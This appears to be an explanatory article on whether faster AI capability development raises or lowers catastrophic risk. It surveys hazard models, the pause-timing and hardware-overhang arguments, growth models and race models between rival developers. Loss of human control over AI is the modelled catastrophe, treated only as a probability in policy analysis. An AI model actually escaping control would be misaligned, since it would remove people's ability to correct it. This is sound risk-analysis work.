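# How the speed of AI capability development affects safety

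## What "speed" means here, and how it could affect safety

The speed of AI capability development is the rate at which AI systems gain new abilities, such as writing working software or carrying out research. People in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, have long disagreed about whether a faster rate makes the technology more dangerous. Many people who worry about AI think it does. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk into causal chains, found nine speakers who argued that capability advances quickly, safety work, governance and public understanding lag behind, and the world enters a sudden transition that it poorly understands. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That same month, 1,171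 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to slow automated AI research. There is also a serious argument that delay is itself dangerous.

People in this debate use "speed" to mean several things. Development speed is how much AI capability increases per calendar month. Capability means what a system can do, as shown by tests or real work. Release cycle length is the time between one model's release and the next. Decision speed is how quickly a system or an institution must act, which determines how long people have to check the action.

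These kinds of speed can vary independently. A company that ships a small update every six weeks may develop AI as fast as one that ships a large update once a year, but its testers get much less time with each model, while the other company's testers face a bigger jump. Decision speed can cause trouble even without any development. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that some automated operations in computer security already run faster than human deliberation. That would remain true if every company stopped training new models. An accident in which software acted before anyone could step in is therefore good evidence about decision speed, but weak evidence about whether the developers should have spent two years building the software instead of one.

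### Hazard and safety knowledge

Safety means a low probability of serious harm, from a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals to the permanent loss of human control over AI. Most formal work covers only the extreme end of that range, and a result about extinction may not hold for ordinary accidents.

Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. For a worn tyre, it is the chance of a blowout in each month of driving, given that the tyre has lasted until then. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe over a year.

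Hazard has two sources, a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in existence. It builds up over time, like the chance of a fire in a house with faulty wiring. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a new, untried level of capability. It is like the danger of switching the current back on after an electrician has rewired the house, which comes from the change and doesn't depend on how long the job took. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treated the arrival of superintelligence as a single large step. Gan's model has both hazards at every level, since a company must train each stronger model (a step) and then keep it in use (a state).

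Safety knowledge is what people know about making models behave as intended and about limiting harm. Gan assumes that research adds to a stock of this knowledge, which protects every later model, much as builders who learn why one roof collapsed can apply the lesson to later roofs. But that lesson may be less useful for a roof made of a different material, and safety knowledge may likewise be less useful for models that differ from the ones studied.

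Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. People, AI agents and data centres can form this loop together, provided that the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that no single program has to rewrite itself. Chips, energy, experiments and diminishing returns can all limit the loop, so progress will not necessarily accelerate out of control. The loop matters for safety mainly because development can speed up, leaving less time at the later, more dangerous levels of capability than at the early ones.

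If nobody learned anything by waiting, slowing down could only hurt. Step hazard would be the same at any pace, because the same steps have to be taken, and state hazard would be worse on the slow path, which takes longer. The argument for slowing on these grounds therefore depends on safety knowledge growing quickly enough to outweigh the longer exposure. How quickly it grows is unknown. Gan (2026) says in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

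### How speed could reduce safety

Faster development affects safety most directly by giving researchers less time to learn. If researchers add to safety knowledge month by month, a developer that reaches a given capability level a year early does so with a year's less knowledge. It also starts work on each later model knowing less than it otherwise would have. How much knowledge is lost depends on what researchers would have done with the year, and on whether their findings about weaker models hold for stronger ones.

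Speed can also affect safety by reducing the time available for checking. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way of changing the outcome to have real control. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. High decision speed takes away the reviewer's time, and a short release cycle does something similar to the people who test models, who may still be studying one version when the next arrives. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a mismatch between how often consequential changes reach users and how long people need to assess and respond to them. They note that existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and that a company can hold back a release until its safeguards are ready, but the mismatch becomes dangerous when companies deploy anyway.

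Developers may rush deployment because of rivals, since each gains by going faster than the others when there is a prize for arriving first. In Gan's account of competing laboratories, a developer keeps the whole benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger its haste creates, so an extra month of testing can seem not worthwhile to the company even when everyone else would benefit. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of these companies, describes the same pressure, though the signatories have an interest in how the public sees their conduct.

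Sienicki and Sienicki accept that competition can push developers towards risks they would rather avoid, but argue that the effect has to be established in the setting under study. Liability, coordination between firms and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the result. Economic theory supports this caution. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that a first-mover advantage can induce premature release, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence. In that model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market.

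The last route is through law and public opinion, which adapt slowly. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Amodei is an interested party because he heads Anthropic, an AI developer that any such law would govern, but there is little doubt that legislation is slow. He argues that rules written early may miss their target because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. By this reasoning, rules written in 2023 or 2024 might well have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Faster development makes the dilemma worse by shortening the period in which a danger is clear enough to legislate against and still small enough to contain.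 The public has the same difficulty foreseeing AI's effects, since people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like another consumer app.

### How speed could improve safety

The case for speed begins with the risk of stopping while a technology is only partly safe, because state hazard keeps accumulating. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, and that a richer society will sacrifice more for safety, so growth brings forward a period of low risk. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The 2024 argument concerns an acceleration of all technology, including protective technology, and allows for exceptions where policy fails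 badly enough or where acceleration itself adds to the danger. Critics of fast AI development believe that AI is such an exception because its capabilities are advancing faster than protections against it, so the result does not refute them.

McAleese pointed out that delay also prolongs other dangers, such as asteroids, pandemics and weapons, that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from. McAleese's very uncertain guess was that another year of work on making AI behave as intended would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. If so, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it raised all other existential risks combined by less than one percentage point. Natural disasters pose an existential risk of only about 1 in 10,000 per century, so the comparison depends on dangers that people create.

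Another argument is that careful developers need to stay ahead of careless ones. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause could backfire, including by shifting the work to less scrupulous actors, less cooperative states or secret programmes. The argument has some force, but it is about relative speed. It gives a careful developer a reason to keep its lead, but not to want the whole field to move faster. It also requires somebody to judge which developers are careful, and each company has an interest in being judged careful.

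Better tools for safety research may be the most interesting of the possible benefits, because they directly affect how fast researchers learn. Before the most capable systems exist, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress for weeks or months after that, then perhaps a year of slower but still fast gains, followed by diminishing returns. If this is right, a month of waiting is worth much more at some stages than at others, and it may be best to develop quickly and then pause before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the burst of progress is a forecast, and a company under pressure from rivals might skip the pause that the plan depends on.

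Finally, the benefits of AI would arrive sooner. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a technology that cured disease and ageing could save many people who would die before a later one arrived. Bostrom's analysis deliberately considers only the interests of people now alive. Someone who gives weight to future generations could accept a much longer delay in exchange for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. A society might knowingly accept more danger to get cures sooner, but cures make the faster path safer, in the sense defined above, only to the extent that they remove other causes of catastrophe.

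### The causal question

All these routes could operate at once, so the question is their net effect. Suppose the same developer reaches the same level of capability sooner in one scenario and later in another. In which scenario is serious harm less likely, counting the months leading up to that level as well as those after it?

To see how speed affects safety, it is important to compare fast and slow developers when their models are equally capable. If they are compared on the same date, the slow developer has the weaker model and may look safer for that reason alone, even if developing it slowly did nothing to make it safer.

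Two delays of equal length could also have opposite effects on safety, depending on what happens during them. Gan's paper on risk ceilings distinguishes a pause in which all the computing power goes to customers from one in which the power freed from capability work goes to safety research. Only the second uses the extra time for dedicated learning. Bostrom adds that a pause could create an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving while the training of new models stops, the end of the pause could bring a sudden leap that is more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

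Nobody can observe both a faster and a slower version of the same history. Comparing different companies is a poor substitute, since a fast developer probably also has more money, stronger rivals and perhaps a larger safety team, and rivalry can lead a company both to hurry and to neglect safety. The worst outcomes have never occurred, so there is no rate to calculate. The common claim that AI capability is growing faster than our ability to control it is also hard to test. Sienicki and Sienicki call this idea the "capability–control gap", but note that the two quantities have no common scale, that a widening gap may still leave an adequate safety margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

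The remaining evidence is indirect. Formal models can compare a faster and a slower history and show which assumptions decide the result, but Gan states that the baseline numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the risk. Experiments can isolate the cause by giving only some participants a deadline or a rival, though the stakes are small and the tasks short. Fields such as drug approval and scientific publishing involve real stakes and deadlines, but a new drug does not help to invent its successor, as a new AI system might. Measurements of AI can establish whether capability is growing faster and whether testing time is shrinking, but not whether these changes make AI less safe. Incident reports can document haste in a particular case, but seldom show whether the same thing would have happened at a slower pace. Deliberate slowdowns come closest to the ideal comparison. However,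 developers choose when to slow down and may do so because they have already seen something alarming, while their rivals carry on.

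## Models of a single developer: when does going slower lower the risk?

Gan begins with the simplest case, a single developer with no rivals that is free to choose its own pace. The model covers the "takeoff period" between two milestones from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which outdoes the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing power ("compute") into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers, and reaches the second milestone 18 months after the first. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI.

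### The hazard equation

At any moment, the hazard of catastrophe per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is capability, scaled from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. A system of capability F has a monthly state hazard of h(F). Development speed, dF/dt, is the capability gained per month, and k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, so the step hazard per month is k(F) · dF/dt. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which Gan measures by the protection it gives. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both hazards, at the present level of capability and at every later one.

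The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of λ over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's baseline, H is 1.39 at full speed, so the probability is 75 percent.

At the usual 5 percent share, safety research adds 0.086 to S each month. A year of it adds 1.03, which cuts the hazard at every later level by almost two thirds, since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36. Most of the case for delay in this model depends on this reduction.

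### Two limiting cases

If safety research achieves nothing, S stays at zero and slowing down can only add risk, because it prolongs the exposure to state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged. If state hazard were a constant 1 percent a month and there were no step hazard, the probability of catastrophe would be 16 percent for an 18-month takeoff and 26 percent for a 30-month one. In Gan's own scenario, cutting capability research enough to stretch the takeoff from 18 to 30 months raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points if safety research is useless.

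If the only danger is step hazard and safety knowledge grows steadily with time, then the more a developer slows down, the lower the risk. A slower developer takes the same steps, but takes each one later and so with more knowledge. The extra time adds no risk, because in this case a system is harmless while its capabilities aren't changing. Delaying every step by a year reduces the total hazard to 0.36 of what it was.

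Gan shows that delay can raise the risk even when safety research works. This happens if all the danger is state hazard and is the same at every level of capability. Knowledge grows with calendar time, so the developer is equally well protected in month ten whether it has advanced quickly or slowly, and a slower takeoff only adds months of exposure at the end. Delay reduces state hazard only if later systems are more dangerous than earlier ones, so that a developer can learn while its systems are still fairly harmless.

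### The value of a month

With both kinds of hazard present, delay has a benefit and a cost. Gan calls the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay saves the "value of a month". For a developer that slows down by cutting its research share x, the value is V = H′(x)/τ(x), where H′(x) is the hazard that a slightly larger share would add and τ(x) is the number of months that it would save. The version for a short pause, from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, is easier to interpret:

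value of a month = m·A − w

Pausing for a month lowers the risk if m·A is larger than w, where A is the total remaining hazard, m is the fraction of it that a month of learning removes, and w is the hazard from pausing for that month.

At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.00235, so a one-month pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117. This is a very good time to pause and learn because the first system is almost harmless and nearly all the danger lies ahead. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 by the end of the takeoff. If it stayed at that final level, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent. A developer that pauses near the end therefore keeps a very dangerous system running to make a short remaining period safer. A pause starts to raise cumulative hazard at month 15.9 if safety research continues at its usual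 share, at month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability researchers' compute into safety, and at month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers.

A shorter takeoff makes slowing down less valuable. At 50 percent research in an 18-month takeoff, a month of extra knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 and a month of extra exposure raises it by 0.026. Gan found that in a nine-month takeoff with the same total risk, the reduction is 0.110 but the increase is 0.064, because the same risk is concentrated in half the time.

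Gan's preference for early pauses conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, when smarter AIs could help with safety research and governance. The two views differ on how safety research works. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of research is equally productive at every stage and that lessons from early models apply fully to later ones. Gan also tried other assumptions, using a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety. Under the baseline assumptions, it is best to start the pause immediately, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. An immediate start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best start moves much later, to month 9.2, only if research triples in productivity and half of early knowledge also becomes useless. Starting then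 leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for starting immediately, so pausing too early adds little risk even in this case.

### Growing compute and the hardware overhang

A developer that cuts its research share slows down less than one might expect, because the supply of compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. The arrival date T(x) of top-expert-dominating AI, for a research share x, then satisfies

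e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε · (e^(γT₀) − 1)

where x₀ is the full-speed share of 50 percent, T₀ is 18 months, ε is ½ (for the square root) and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every 12 months. In 18 months, capacity grows by a factor of 2.83, so the last bracket is 1.83. Halving the research share to 25 percent multiplies this by √2, giving 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. Research capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor. Gan's developer has therefore halved its research effort and delayed arrival by only about four months. If compute had stood still, the same cut would have stretched 18 months to more than 25. To double the takeoff to 36 months, the developer would have to cut its research share from 50 percent to about 3.4 percent.

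The same arithmetic underlies the hardware overhang objection to pauses, where the overhang is a stock of unused chips. Suppose a developer stops capability research for a year at the first milestone, then resumes at its usual 50 percent share with four times as much compute. By Gan's formula for pauses, it finishes at about month 23, so the 12-month pause delays the finish by only about five months. Once research resumes, it takes about 11 months instead of 18. People who supported the pause to give society more time would get a long wait at the safest level and then a quicker passage through the most dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project describes the compute left unused under an international agreement as "dry tinder", which could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

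In Gan's model, however, the quicker passage is an advantage. Step hazard is proportional to speed, so a developer that moves twice as fast faces twice the hazard for half the time. Its total step hazard is unchanged, but it spends fewer months at each dangerous level. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it. The pause itself adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, and the faster climb afterward subtracts 0.201. If the pause starts after month 12.8 and nobody learns anything during it, it raises the risk.

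This does little to answer people who worry about an overhang, because they fear that large, sudden gains are more dangerous than the same gains spread out. Gan acknowledges that the result could change if hazard rose more than in proportion to speed, which seems quite plausible. A developer that gains in one month what used to take three has a third of the time to test each new system, but k(F) does not depend on testing time.

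A limit on research after the pause would deal with much of the problem. Since compute quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can repeat the original 18-month path with 12.5 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety research or customers. The overhang is dangerous mainly if the pause ends with no rule to replace it. Its size is uncertain. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever developers do, but a long pause might discourage investment in chips. On the other hand, more than chips could accumulate during a pause. The AI Futures Project points out that companies could generate training data to use afterwards, and that people would keep making models cheaper to run.

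### Models of economic growth and timing

In Gan's model a developer gets safety mainly by taking time. In the growth model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, society buys it by giving up consumption, and this is a large part of why they look more kindly on speed. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, summarise their hazard as

hazard = constant × C^a × x^b

where C is consumption, x is the fraction of output that people consume and do not set aside for safety, and a and b determine how strongly each one matters. Growth raises C and with it the hazard. But as people get richer, another unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they lower x. Risk can then rise for a while and later fall, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist's curve on which inequality rises and then falls as a country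 develops. Faster growth brings the falling part forward.

This result depends on a richer society spending more on safety, and spending it well enough. Growiec and Prettner note that a failure to coordinate could prevent this. They also consider a world in which an AI makes the decisions. If its values became fixed before anyone realised that growth adds to extinction risk, the AI might underestimate the danger and fail to act. The later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on a risky technology already existing. If standing still were perfectly safe, going faster could not reduce risk by shortening the time people are exposed to it.

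The result is also hard to apply to AI because money may buy safety too slowly. In Gan's scenario, a developer that moves all its compute into safety research has 20 times the usual amount but learns only 2.74 times as fast. If returns diminish at roughly that rate, a society that becomes enormously rich within 18 months could not buy ten years' worth of safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger for growth over decades than for a takeoff of a year or two.

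Other models compare the danger of launching an advanced AI with the danger of waiting. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work would increase the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the chance that something else wipes humanity out that year. The answer depends mainly on this background danger. If it is low, humanity should wait until little further improvement is possible. Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might then encourage them to launch sooner.

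Bostrom counts ordinary deaths during the wait as a harm of delay, and his result depends on the assumption that only people now alive matter. If those people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, launching at once increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If they could expect only 60 more years with superintelligence, the cut-off would fall to 33 percent. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety work progresses fairly slowly, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and with very slow progress waiting barely reduces the risk.

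In Bostrom's model, every year of safety work lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, so these results don't imply that speed makes AI safer. Bostrom asks how much of that risk is worth accepting, given that people die of other causes during the wait.

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) considers when society should continue with rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could raise growth but could also cause human extinction. As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that carries a constant extinction risk every year, and the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people who already live comfortably would gain little from being ten times richer, they should not risk their lives for it. The tolerable risk is much greater if AI also reduces mortality, since extra years of life keep their value better than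 extra goods. Because the original model has a constant annual risk and no safety learning, the only benefit of a pause is the danger it avoids while it lasts. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety progress during pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses, which is another reason to treat the numbers from such models with caution. The corrected code found that some pause was best in certain cases.

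Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly businesses should adopt a technology whose risks society learns about over time. In the published version, they conclude that adoption should be gradual. They also find that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because more could be lost if it is widely used before anyone knows how harmful it is. The key assumption is that society learns by waiting. Joshua Gans found that if society instead learns from adoption itself, this generally favours faster adoption, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Experience with AI suggests that both kinds of learning occur, since some faults are found in a laboratory and others only after millions of people have used a product.

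*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by doing and by waiting. Restraint today has option value because society can still halt the technology if it turns out to be too dangerous. The paper shows that an adaptive speed limit, which changes with what people have learned, is robust to differences in how a firm learns and what it wants. Bostrom reaches a similar recommendation by adding safety tests to his model. The developer's best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than follow a fixed launch date. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

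### How much depends on the inputs

Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which gave the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the fall to around 40 percent under regulation "for the sake of example". It said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. When Gan recalculates the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a month of delay at the full-speed research share reduces cumulative hazard by 0.017, compared with 0.083 in the baseline. The total hazard is also much smaller, so the month removes about 6 percent of it in both cases.

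The estimate of how productive safety research is has even less support, because Gan had no measurements and worked backwards. He treated the regulation in the example as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The result was 0.086 a month, which gives the factor of 0.36. Citing that factor as evidence that a year of delay is valuable would be circular, because Gan assumed the delay was valuable in order to calculate it.

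It may also be too favourable to delay. The AI Futures Project had in mind a regulatory cap on risk, enforced by outside assessors. The organisation argued that, besides slowing developers down, such a cap would give them reason to withdraw a misaligned model, choose safer designs and pay for better monitoring. If these measures account for part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, a year of learning must account for less of it than Gan assumes.

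Gan varied the productivity of safety research while keeping the dangers of the underlying systems the same:

| Productivity of safety research, relative to baseline | Catastrophe probability at full speed | Catastrophe probability after a 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 6% |

The pause lowers the risk a great deal in every row, and by the most percentage points near the middle of the table. This is because very productive research makes even a fast takeoff much safer, leaving less risk for a pause to remove. Slowing down adds risk when safety research is nearly useless, but the table doesn't extend down to that case.

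Three other assumptions favour an early pause. Gan places three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which a developer at full speed covers in the last three months, so waiting at the start adds very little risk. If early systems were more dangerous than this, waiting would add more. The model also excludes any danger after top-expert-dominating AI arrives, on the assumption that such an AI, if still under human control, can help make its successors safe. If the danger continued, knowledge gained late would be more valuable. Finally, safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount, so researchers with eight times as many chips at the end of the takeoff learn no faster than at the beginning. If they did learn faster, late delay would be more useful.

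A developer can also become safer without slowing down. Gan finds that a developer can cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent by moving compute from its customers to safety research early in the takeoff, while still reaching every capability level on its original date. Customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff. For the same loss to customers, the best rule that also slowed capability research lowered the probability of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

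Since so much is uncertain, it helps to know which policies work under many assumptions. Gan compared several policies under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work. A pause that moves research compute into safety lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. Fixed minimum shares of compute for safety and for customers, which limit capability research from the start, lowered it by 15 to 71 points. But a rule that lets developers use only older models for their research, which causes most of its delay late in the takeoff, had effects ranging from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise.

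## Models of rival developers: why each moves faster than all would choose

A developer deciding whether to wait weighs what it would gain against what it would lose. If it has rivals, the losses may include its lead. In most models, competing developers take more risk than they would if they decided together. The models differ on how much more, and on whether it helps for rivals to know about each other's progress.

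### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

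Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also the team's expected payoff. If it concedes, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the trailing team. Overtaking is the better choice when

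s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose safety of at most Δ/e without giving the trailing team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. The trailing team's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it overtakes, with a 30 percent chance of success, or stays behind, with a 60 percent chance of a rival's success that it values at half as much. The more capable team wins in both cases, but it has to give up a lot of safety to secure the win.

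Lower enmity helps because losing matters less to each firm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses the same model to study a windfall clause, in which firms promise early on to share their winnings. If no clear leader has emerged, such a promise can in theory bring complete safety and raise every firm's expected payoff. The firms would have to trust each other to pay, which may be hard for companies that are already racing.

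More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With more teams, the best two tend to be closer in capability, so the winner can take fewer precautions without losing. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives an average risk of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five, if enmity is 1, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every team knows every other team's capability.

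More surprisingly, information about capabilities usually increases the danger. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. It is 33 percent if each knows only its own and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to cut precautions slightly. A slight cut makes its AI more dangerous in every race it would have won anyway, and helps only in the few races where a slightly higher score changes the winner. A team that knows its rival is just behind can see exactly how much safety it has to give up to win.

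Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and teams differ little in capability, the race can be safer if every team knows every team's capability than if each knows only its own, though it is still safest when no team knows any capability, even its own. And if teams know only their own capabilities and these vary widely, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

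The result on information also depends on the smallest lead being enough to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, varied how decisive a small lead is and found that races are usually more dangerous when it is more decisive. In their model, revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and have more reason to neglect safety when they discover they are close.

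Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut safety to finish first, but the model does not determine how many months this saves or what people could have learned in that time. The model is therefore better evidence that rivalry leads to carelessness than that fast development is dangerous in itself.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but slows AGI's arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

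When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose five identical firms race for a prize worth 100, the winner's AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 60. Each firm has a 10 percent chance of winning safely, for an expected gain of 10. Its expected loss from catastrophe is 30, so the race is worth −20 to it. All five would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that drops out gives up the expected gain of 10 and can still lose 60 if another firm's AI causes a catastrophe. It gains by leaving only if that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50 percent to below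 33 percent, and one of five firms leaving probably wouldn't lower it that much.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about countries. If a country would suffer equally from a catastrophe whoever caused it, that harm cancels out when it compares moving first with moving second, and the fear of coming second determines its choice. This argument holds only if the rival is about as likely as it is to cause the catastrophe. A country that expects its rival to be slower or more careful reduces the danger by waiting.

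Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that a firm may support industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. An AI executive who calls for regulation while spending billions on development may therefore be sincere.

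How soon a race will end also matters. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used an evolutionary model in which more successful strategies spread among developers. In the model, developers who ignore safety win short races but aren't guaranteed to win long ones, and a rule that suits one kind of race can do harm in another. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advised regulators to estimate how long each race will probably last and to give priority to those that will end soonest.

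### Rivals who can watch and respond

The firms in Bueno de Mesquita's model and the teams in Armstrong's make one decision and never see how their rivals react. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, below 1. There is no risk while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. If either firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

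The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves by rising together in step with the threshold. What they can sustain depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard under which racing would be worth as much as it is under the true, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cut-offs | Racing or pacing |
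| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing from every starting point |

The lower cut-off, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, both firms do better by racing, so neither has a reason to cooperate. The upper cut-off, (1 − g)α, is the growth that a leader gives up when it slows to the threshold while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than this, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety rising at half of full speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

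Between the cut-offs, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. They need confidence in each other more than a change in their incentives. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. This is encouraging, but the firms in the model know exactly how large the hazard is and where the threshold lies, and real developers know neither. Pacing fails if safety starts too far behind, because the leader would rather race forever than wait as long as pacing would require.

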